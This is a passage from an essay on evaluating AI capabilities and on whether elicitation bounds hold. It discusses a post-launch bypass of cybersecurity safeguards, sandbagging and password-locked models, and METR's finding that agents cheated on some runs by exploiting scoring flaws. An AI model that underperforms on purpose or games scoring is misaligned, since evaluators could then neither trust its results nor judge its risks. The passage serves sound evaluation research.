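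Fable 5 is a more recent example, although the testing covered its safeguards rather than its skills. Before launch, Anthropic's staff, AISI and members of the public in a paid bug-hunting scheme tried to break the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but not impossible. Within three days of the launch, outsiders found a partial bypass that alarmed the US government. It may have been too narrow to refute Anthropic's conclusion, but a large and varied group of testers had missed it.

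Redwood Research's solution is to repeat the test as methods improve and to treat each result as valid only until the next one. This is sensible for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model if a new scaffold makes it dangerous. But if tests run every six months, a method that appears the day after a test could go unexamined for half a year. For open-weight models, repeating the test can reveal a danger, but nobody can take back the copies that people have already downloaded.

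The argument also assumes that the model will do no better for its users than for equally capable testers. Sandbagging would break that assumption, but so could ordinary training on human examples, which testers often use. The model may work best in ways that no person would demonstrate. Redwood Research notes that on a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did. A model that learned to imitate people's slower approach might do worse than one that used its own.

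### Scores that are too high

All these efforts push scores up, which creates the opposite risk that scores overstate what a model can do. The model may have seen the answers in training, for example. METR's guidelines recommend excluding a task only when there is specific evidence of this, such as long passages copied from a published solution, or a perfect program written in one go where a person would need to test and debug. A surprisingly high score isn't enough, because a developer that wanted its model to look harmless could then dismiss every impressive result as memorization.

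Agents also cheat, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR used another model to check 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs. It flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and judged that 14, fewer than 4 per cent of the runs checked, were real cheating. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. Leaving out the seven faulty tasks as well would have raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, almost double the original estimate.

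Tuning to the test is harder to see because it can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. Suppose a team tries 20 scaffolds on the same 100 tasks, and each has a true success rate of 50 per cent. The best will score about 59 per cent by luck alone. If the team reports that score, it overstates the model's ability by 9 points. The score should fall back to about 50 per cent if the team runs the winning scaffold on fresh tasks, which is the main reason for keeping a separate test set.

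As an extreme case, METR's report calculates the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matches the best real agent's result on each task. The result was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR doesn't think anyone could build an agent that comes close to this with one attempt per task. An evaluator who reported the best result on every task as full elicitation would be describing performance that no user can get from a single model.

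### Evidence that a bound has held

METR's guidelines propose two checks after an evaluation. Another team tries to improve the result significantly, and someone later compares the model's actual performance with the projection. Both checks work better if the original testers commit to a prediction in advance, for instance that nobody using published methods and 50 million tokens per attempt will exceed 60 per cent on these tasks within six months.

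The second team should be independent and have more time and money than the people the bound is about. It should use new tasks of the same kind, so that it can't beat the bound just by tuning to the old ones. It also needs the same version of the model, because developers often update their products. The provider can also look for customers who have exceeded the bound, since one such case would refute it.

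Testers should also try their methods on models that certainly lack the skill and on password-locked models whose locks they haven't seen before. But Redwood Research points out that somebody has to build the locked models, so these can only hide skills that people already know how to bring out.

One bound that survives for six months is weak evidence, since perhaps nobody tried hard to break it. A record of many bounds would be more persuasive, but it would take a long time to build. If 20 bounds in a row survived serious attempts to break them, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. That rate might be acceptable for claims about how well a model repairs software, but it would be far too high for claims that a model can't help someone start an epidemic. For those, the provider would still need safeguards that work even if the testers are wrong.
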